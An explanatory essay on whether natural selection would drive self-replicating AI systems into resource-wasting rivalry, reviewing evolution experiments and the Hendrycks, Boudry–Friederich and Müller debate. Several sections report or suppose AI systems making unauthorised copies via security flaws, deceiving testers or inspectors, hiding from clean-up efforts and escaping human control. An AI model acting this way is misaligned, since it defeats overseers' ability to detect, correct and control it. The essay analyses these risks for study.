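Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96 per cent of the human-written ones, but each was specialised against its own training opponent and, on average, beat or tied with only 28 per cent.

The researchers then ran many rounds from 96 starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors. On average, champions from later rounds beat or tied with more of these opponents, which they had not faced in training. One of the better warriors beat 80 per cent of the human-written ones.

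Across the 96 runs, the champions also became more alike in behaviour, as measured by which opponents they did well against, while their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to eyes, which have evolved separately in different animals. The convergence was weak, showed up only when they combined many runs, and would take an exponentially growing number of rounds to complete.

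Past opponents mattered in *Digital Red Queen* much as they did in Avida. When each champion faced only the one before it, the runs produced many rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Making each champion face as many as ten previous ones reduced the number of cycles by 77 per cent. The researchers supplied this memory of past opponents, whereas in Avida it evolved among the parasites.

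None of this shows warriors using more resources over time, because every warrior executes one instruction per step and the rules limit its code to 100 instructions. The most successful warriors split into many parallel threads, which makes them hard to kill, but the threads share that one instruction per step. A warrior has no offspring to raise and does nothing except fight, so its commitment share is one from the start. The experiment is good evidence that varied opponents favour general skill, but it cannot show whether rivalry would draw resources away from other activities.

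*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) also uses an outside program to do the copying. Language-model agents earn money by answering arithmetic problems. When an agent goes bankrupt, the program replaces it with a new one, whose instructions are an altered copy of those given to one of the five most profitable agents.

### Language models that copy themselves

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) studied language models that take part in their own reproduction. They can do so in several ways, which differ in what the offspring inherits and how variation arises.

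| How the model reproduces | Source of inherited variation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It copies the file of numbers ("weights") that its training produced | none | copies exactly, so cannot evolve |
| It writes out a text "genome" from which a new model is trained | errors in writing the text | selection improves copying |
| It expresses a program that copies and alters its weights | random changes to the weights | populations die out, stop changing or improve a little and stall |
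| It trains a child on samples of its own output | errors in writing the genome | the genome passes on almost exactly, the knowledge only in part |
| It copies its weights and trains the copy further on an inherited text | changes to the text | Hintze did not test this |

For the text genomes, Hintze used models that are tiny by current standards, with between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The coding agent Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genomes under Hintze's direction, so these replicators did not arise on their own. They also needed a closed environment, which Hintze calls the box, to run the genome, train the offspring and draw text from it.

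A language model picks each piece of text at random, weighted by probability, so it sometimes miscopies its genome. In the first lineage, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. The errors in the rest were all fatal, because nearly every part of the genome was working code. Hintze then added text that the offspring copied but did not use. One mutant passed a change in that text to all 20 of its offspring, and one of those offspring passed it to all 20 of its own, which shows that copying errors can be inherited.

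To see whether selection could improve copying, Hintze started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor replicator. Each model had a budget of 40 units of computation. The first model used 15.6 units on its own training and one on each offspring, so it had 24 offspring, but only about 5.5 per cent of its copies were exact. The next generation was a random sample of all the offspring.

The population nearly died out early, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce in the first three generations after the start. After 16 generations, 92 per cent of copies were exact. All the working models in the last generation had inherited the same two mutations, both of which improved the training of the offspring.

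In an earlier run, the box chose parents by how little computation they used. A mutant that barely trained its model won 99 of the 100 places as a parent, but its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. This was not evolutionary suicide in the biologists' sense, because natural selection could not have spread a sterile type. The mutant took over only because the rule rewarded using little computation instead of producing working offspring.

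Hintze also followed single lineages over hundreds of steps, using an outside program to choose the best child at each step. When the program selected for accurate copying that used little computation, the computation needed for a copy fell more than 20,000-fold in one lineage. The same genome contained a story that the models copied but never used, and the story lost about 40 per cent of its length. Another lineage carried 100 facts that did not affect selection, and after 300 steps only 84 of its answers to questions about them were correct.

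A third lineage carried a controller for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. The game score determined which child continued, and after 107 steps the controller played perfectly. Meanwhile, the computation needed for each copy doubled because nothing selected against the increase.

These models competed for places in the next generation, but they could not attack, exploit or resist one another. The experiments therefore show adaptation to chosen tasks and natural selection on copying, but not an arms race.

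### Copying a larger model

Hintze tested a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters and is among the smallest available. It was too small to write a replicating genome on its own, so Hintze trained it to reproduce one. A new model then learned from samples of this parent model's output.

The child model learned to copy the genome long before it acquired much of the parent's knowledge. After training on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), it beat guessing on standard tests by only about a third as much as the parent did. Hintze expects every later generation to lose more, because models trained on other models' output tend to lose whatever is rare in it.

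That child took about three days to produce on a consumer graphics card. Producing 100 better ones, each trained on ten billion tokens, would take the same card about four and a half years. Hintze concludes that evolving a population of good copies is infeasible for now, and that replication by teaching is not yet technically or economically feasible for large models, though cheaper hardware and better methods could change this.

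### Exact copying as an end to evolution

Copying a model's weights avoids most of this expense, but exact copies have no variation for selection to act on. Hintze therefore tested tiny models that each expressed a program for copying the model's weights with small random changes. An outside program scored the models on the block-catching game and gave those with higher scores more offspring. Hintze evolved 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations.

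The models improved from 50 per cent on the game to an average of only 57 to 60 per cent. Most changes that affected the program damaged its ability to copy itself, and at the highest mutation rate most populations died out. Twelve other populations survived but stopped evolving, because a mutation disabled the step that altered the weights and made every later copy exact.

Selection can favour such a change even though it rules out later improvement. Suppose two types have equally many offspring, but mutations kill 10 per cent of one type's offspring while the other copies itself exactly. The ratio of exact copiers to mutating types then grows by about 11 per cent each generation, so the exact copiers can go from 1 per cent of the population to half in 44 generations. The mutating type might eventually produce a better variant, but it may disappear first.

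*Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008), an earlier Avida study, found that populations adapted best over the long run with about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. When mutation rates could evolve, they fell far below that level, and the populations ended up less well adapted. The researchers also had programs with the best long-term rate compete with otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The programs without mutations drove the others extinct in all 50 runs, in fewer than 40 generations.

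Selection favored low mutation rates because most mutations are immediately harmful, while useful ones can take a long time to appear. When Clune and colleagues built a simpler world in which small steps led steadily to improvement, mutation rates evolved close to the best level. In the original, more complicated world, the rates fell too low even when the rewarded operations changed regularly.

Living organisms also evolve low mutation rates, but they cannot reach zero. More accurate copying takes resources, and once errors are rare, selection to reduce them further becomes too weak to overcome chance. A computer can copy a file without error using almost no resources. Hintze therefore argues that the evolution of self-copying language models may limit itself. A lineage that copied itself exactly could still multiply and compete, but it could not evolve a response to a rival.

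This limit might not hold against an enemy that keeps evolving. In Zaman and colleagues' experiments, mutations that switched a host from one operation to another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved without them. The parasites had favoured lineages that could change quickly. Neither Hintze nor Clune and colleagues tested exact copiers against an evolving parasite.

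## Does the analogy hold for self-replicating AI systems?

Some writers expect natural selection to shape AI systems much as it has shaped living things. In its strongest form, the argument has five steps:

1. AI systems will leave copies that inherit their variations.
2. These systems will compete for limited computing power, energy and money.
3. Systems that put more of their resources into rivalry will leave more copies.
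4. Nothing will stop this process.
5. Most resources will therefore go into rivalry, and too few will be left for human needs.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet the conditions for natural selection, and that competition between companies and between armies will favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Hendrycks warns that arms races among such systems could waste resources, but does not argue that rivalry would consume nearly all of them, and accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition.

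Two older works come closer to the strong conclusion. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled colonists spreading through space. The fastest colonists reach new places first, so selection at the frontier favours those that turn local resources into new ships most quickly, whatever they leave behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), described futures in which everything people value in life dies out because minds without it compete better. He argued that, under some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this.

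### Do AI systems inherit variation?

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some individuals leave more offspring than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems easily meet all three conditions. Users adapt one model to many purposes, developers reuse code, data and designs from earlier models, and successful products attract more users and imitators.

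Exact copies of a model add no variation, as Hintze's experiments showed, but people can alter a model between copies, and AI systems can help design new models, so variation is likely to continue. It is less clear whether this variation will lead to the kind of evolution that produces rivalry in animals.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for Darwinian evolution, but argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Animals mostly inherit small, undirected changes from their parents. AI developers make large, planned changes and borrow ideas from competitors, so a useful feature can spread even if the lineage that first had it does not. Boudry and Friederich think this weakens natural selection. Bacteria give some reason to doubt that, because they also pass genes between lineages and still evolve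 resistance to antibiotics quickly. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* suggests that AI systems could borrow code in a similar way, without waiting for a lucky mutation.

AI systems can already copy themselves. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites experiments in which language-model systems did so without explicit instructions, and others in which they exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. Hintze asked nine leading models to write a small self-replicating language model, and five succeeded. But Hintze thinks people would easily notice a leading model spreading covertly, because such models are so large.

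### Breeding or wild evolution?

Hendrycks treats selection by people as a form of natural selection because it meets the same conditions. Boudry and Friederich object that the difference matters a great deal for predicting behaviour. Wild animals tend to protect themselves and seize resources because those that do so leave more offspring. Domesticated animals reproduce only if people let them, and people have often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Developers likewise decide which AI systems to release, change or withdraw, so they can select against systems that seek power.

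An outside party can reverse an arms race, as breeders did with dwarf wheat. They wanted grain, and the varieties they chose compete less with their neighbours. But breeders can also select for rivalry. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred dogs to fight, and that an army could do the same with AI. If two armies each keep whichever system best defeats the other's, an arms race can continue even though people control every copy.

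Companies might also breed selfish systems without meaning to. Hendrycks argues that competition has already led developers to give up safety for performance, for example by switching from programs whose rules people could inspect to neural networks whose workings are obscure. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite commercial competition, because of regulation, liability and, for airlines, passengers who avoided dangerous carriers. They admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and is less well understood. The comparison also depends on who gets hurt. A plane crash harms the airline's own customers, whereas an AI system could help its customers while harming other people, which would give those customers less reason to choose a safer one.

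An experiment provides evidence that a market can change a trait no one chose to change. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* ran populations of 20 language-model agents for 25 rounds under three sets of rules. Two of these were markets, in which agents received 100 units for any answer to an arithmetic problem. One market fined them 500 units for a wrong answer, and the other charged one unit for each token they wrote. In the third, a control group without payments, two randomly chosen agents were replaced each round.

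| Rule | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| fine for wrong answers | 37% and 94% | 312 and 443 |
| charge for each token | 37% and 10% | 309 and 160 |
| random replacement | 38% and 67% | 310 and 383 |

The agents did not know the rules and received no feedback. They all used the same model and differed only in their written instructions. Because tokens carried a charge, selection favored instructions that led to short answers, and the agents became less accurate because they worked through problems less. The changes in the control group were not statistically significant, and its accuracy did not fall, so random changes to the instructions are unlikely to explain the collapse in accuracy.

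The experiment supports Hendrycks's worry about unintended traits more than it supports the idea of an arms race. An agent gained nothing by harming another agent, and where tokens had a price, selection made the agents use fewer of them. Competition for survival can therefore reduce resource use. Selection favours using resources on rivalry only if doing so wins something from a rival.

### Can people keep control of the breeding?

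Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without such control. They doubt that breeding is as safe as it sounds. Their main objection, which Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, is that farmers select animals for traits such as fur colour and milk, which hardly affect how easy the animals are to control, while developers select AI systems for greater cognitive ability. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. That is weak evidence about AI agents, because a chess program can only choose moves.

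Breeders also have to judge a complex system mainly by its behaviour, as Müller and colleagues point out, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. A system that fails disastrously once in every 100,000 uses, on average, has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 tests without failing, but people who use it a million times should expect about ten disasters.

A system could also behave well because it understands that people are testing it. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would already need to be somewhat selfish to hide its motives this way, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair objection to a purely evolutionary explanation, but training could produce the first selfish systems by accident, and selection could then favour those that hid their selfishness best. Boudry and Friederich accept that deceptive AI could be catastrophic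 without natural selection, and say that a Darwinian version would require deception to build up over many generations without developers managing to select against it. Boudry thinks deception currently puts a system at a disadvantage because companies retrain models that show it, though this applies only to deception they detect.

Müller and colleagues also object that control over AI is divided. Many users can copy and modify publicly available models, and some will select for addictive products or for the ability to attack others. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers and dog owners also selected for different things, which produced many breeds rather than one dominant, selfish type. This seems right as long as the breeders want different things. If most of them want to win the same contest, their separate choices could all favor the same traits.

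It may be hard to tell when breeding has given way to an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues think some current methods are close to that point, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the better versions produce more descendants. Boudry points out that people still choose the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need a measurable way to decide when a system can evolve enough to require controls.

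### When AI systems design their successors

People may find it harder to steer AI systems that design their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models programs that design new programs, while people decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants. That amount is the program's fitness. A designed successor may have little in common with its parent, so Harris represents the possible programs as an endlessly branching tree on which a lineage never returns to an earlier design.

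Fitness does not have to rise in this model. If each program designs only one kind of successor, always half as fit as itself, fitness falls towards zero, because people can only choose which of the existing designs multiply.

A program's long-term success also depends on how good its descendants are at designing successors. Suppose program A leaves four successors, but each of its descendants leaves only one, while program B and all its descendants leave two each. In the first generation, A has four descendants and B has two. In the second, both have four, and in the third, B has eight while A still has four.

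Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest level the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as its parent and only ever copies itself. Suppose a program with a fitness of 3 leaves one locked copy for every nine redesigned successors, and those successors and their descendants have a fitness of 1. The locked copies triple each generation while the number of others stays the same, so the locked share rises from 10 per cent to 25, then 50, 75 and 90 per cent.

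Locked copies, which can no longer improve, eventually take over almost the whole population. If fitness has no upper limit, this takeover may not happen. New designs far fitter than any before them may keep appearing, while many of their offspring do not work at all.

High fitness is good for people only if people reward the right things. Harris considers a case in which a program's fitness is the computing power it gets through real ability plus what it gets by deceiving the people who judge it. If ability can add at most 10 units and deception at most 3, average fitness approaches 13 under the locking condition, so selection maximises both. The result assumes that ability and deception evolve independently and that deception always helps. If people often caught deceptive programs and gave them less computing power, selection could favour honesty. Harris suggests using automated tests instead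 of human judgement, which would remove the reward for deceiving people, although programs might still exploit flaws in the tests.

Harris's model does not contain an arms race. Each program has a fixed fitness that doesn't depend on the other programs, whereas the value of a tall stem to a plant depends on how tall its neighbours are. Harris acknowledges that the model leaves out strategic interaction between lineages. The model supports the claim that selection could favour a harmful trait, but not the claim that rivalry would take an ever larger share of resources.

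### What would make AI systems spend heavily on rivalry?

The contest models suggest under what conditions rival AI systems would devote a lot of resources to competing. This is an inference, because biologists and economists developed the models for animals and people.

Rivals spend more when a small lead wins most of the prize. Suppose two AI systems compete for a contract worth 100 in Tullock's model. In the ordinary equilibrium, each spends 12.5 if decisiveness, *r*, is 0.5, and 50 if it is 2. Contests between AI systems could be very decisive if customers can switch easily and all want the same thing, or if one successful cyberattack can disable a rival. They should be less decisive if customers have different needs that several systems can serve.

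Contestants are also likely to risk more when their alternatives to winning are worse. An animal that dies in a fight loses its future offspring, but someone can store an AI system that loses a contest and run it again later. A system with many other uses should therefore risk less on any one contest. If newer systems make a stored system obsolete, however, it may never run again, and it would then be more like a honeybee queen that cannot leave and breed elsewhere. This comparison applies only if selection has favoured systems that persist, or if a system has acquired persistence as a goal in some other way.

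Each contestant puts in less effort when it has many rivals. Only a few companies develop the strongest models, so each might spend heavily, and they might even gain by harming each other if investors or governments judge them only against one another. The number of rivals their AI systems have is less clear, because a million copies that share one budget and work towards one goal may act as a single contestant.

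Training resembles growing antlers, because a company pays for it before the contest and cannot get the money back if it loses. But training also produces abilities that customers can use, so it is not all waste. And unlike antlers, which each animal must grow for itself, training can be done once for any number of copies. If training a model to attack rivals uses 1 million units of computing, that is 1,000 units per copy for 1,000 copies, but only one per copy for a million. AI systems could therefore become heavily armed even though each copy's share of the training is very small. Competing copies would still have to use computing power to attack and defend themselves.

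Copies of one system might cooperate because they are closely related, but this depends on whether they share the traits that selection acts on. The agents in the simulated market shared the same model and still competed, because selection acted on differences in their instructions. Kinship could also lead to larger conflicts between groups, as when closely related worker bees cooperate while their colony competes with others. Hendrycks expects AI systems to favour one another over humans for similar reasons.

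Rivals can also limit the resources they put into competing if they can enforce an agreement. Worker bees police each other without any agreement, but AI systems might be able to negotiate rules, inspect each other's code and punish violations. Hendrycks considers institutions in which cooperators band together against exploiters more promising than kinship or reciprocity. Such institutions would have to detect violations, and a system might show inspectors one version of its code while running another.

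### Foresight can slow or speed up an arms race

Unlike trees, which cannot agree to stay short, AI systems may be able to predict that an arms race will leave them all worse off. Boudry and Friederich doubt that highly intelligent systems would leave their future to blind selection when they could plan it themselves.

Foresight does not remove the temptation to cheat, however. Suppose two systems agree to share a prize of 100 instead of fighting over it, so that each gets 50. One of them could secretly spend 10 on arms and take the whole prize, for a net gain of 90. If the other catches it in time, it gets nothing and has still spent the 10. With a chance *q* of being caught, the cheat's average gain is

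90(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 90 − 100*q*.

Cheating is therefore worthwhile if the chance of being caught is below 40 per cent. Two systems that understand this may both arm, even though both would prefer the agreement.

Foresight can also start an arms race sooner. Natural selection cannot prepare newts for resistance that snakes will evolve a thousand generations later. An AI system that expects a stronger rival next year can arm now, and the rival may predict this and arm even earlier. If attacking first brings a large advantage, both may devote many resources to preparing for a conflict that never happens. Foresight should therefore reduce waste where rivals can verify and enforce an agreement, but may increase it where they cannot.

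Bostrom's proposed remedy is coordination that covers everyone. An agreement among most competitors may fail if outsiders can grow faster by devoting more resources to rivalry. But outsiders have this advantage only if rivalry wins them resources, and the members of a large agreement could pool their own to stop them.

### What if AI systems escape human control?

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could evolve to be selfish and dominant if they reproduced without human supervision and competed for many generations. They compare this to domestic animals going feral. In 2026 Boudry called it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, through an accident or a deliberate release.

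Müller and colleagues point out that efforts to remove these systems could make the survivors harder to control. Suppose 1 per cent of 1,000 uncontrolled copies are good at hiding. A clean-up removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of those good at hiding, leaving about 10 of the first kind and 5 of the second. The share good at hiding has risen from 1 per cent to about a third. But only 15 copies are left, so the clean-up has still helped, provided that another clean-up follows before they multiply.

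Boudry expects a long contest between uncontrolled AI systems and defenders, much like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has permanently won. Boudry also argues that parasites and predators rarely wipe out their victims. This offers limited reassurance, because the brown tree snake wiped out most of Guam's native forest birds. Boudry accepts that humans drove several large animals extinct, but expects well-behaved AI systems to oppose uncontrolled ones.

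Kumar and colleagues think Red Queen dynamics are likely as more language-model systems interact in the real world. Hosts and parasites can keep adapting to each other without devoting a larger share of their resources to the contest, and AI attackers and defenders could likewise keep changing their methods without devoting a larger share of computing power to it.

Müller and colleagues argue that the possible harm is too great to wait for certainty. According to Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend complete and centralised human control over AI reproduction. Boudry disagrees with them mainly about how near the danger is. He supports banning self-replicating AI agents in the wild but thinks current methods are not close to producing a dangerous ecosystem.

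### People who depend on the same resources

Rivalry between AI systems could harm people who take no part in it. This harm should be considered separately from waste among the competing systems, because either can occur without the other. For example, AI systems could use electricity very efficiently for their own purposes and still leave people without enough.

The contestants' total use matters most to people who need the same electricity, and each contestant's share can be a misleading guide to that total. In Tullock's model, a hundred rivals together spend more than two do, although each spends far less. A larger prize also draws in more resources. If *r* is 1 and the prize grows from 100 to 1,000, two rivals together spend 500 instead of 50, although this is still only half the prize's value.

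Suppose a region has 600 units of electricity and its people need 200. If two AI companies competing for a prize use 50 units, there is plenty left. If the prize grows tenfold and they use 500, people are left 100 units short. This can happen even if the companies are far from committing everything they have, and even if their systems are unselfish and under human control. The example assumes that the supply of electricity is fixed and that the companies can outbid everyone else. New power stations could remove the shortage, and a government could reserve the first 200 units for the public.

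Competition can also benefit outsiders, depending on how contestants win. In the simulated market that fined agents for wrong answers, the surviving agents were much more accurate, which would have helped anyone who needed the answers. Much of AI systems' effort benefits people if the systems compete by being useful, but not if they compete by attacking each other or by persuading people to keep using them when they no longer help.

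Hendrycks doubts that people would remain useful enough to bargain for a share. Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer, and systems far more capable than people might gain little from helping them. Kinship would not protect people either, because people and AI systems do not share inherited information in the relevant sense. These arguments apply most strongly once AI systems own resources and choose their own successors. While people allocate computing power, as they do in Harris's model, they can protect their share even if AI systems have no reason to reciprocate.

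According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that humans and AI could one day become a single evolutionary individual, as two microbes did in the origin of complex cells. Selection would then favour AI that helped its human partners to succeed. The idea is speculative, and such a merger would not end rivalry altogether, because the combined individuals could compete with each other and with people who had no AI partner.
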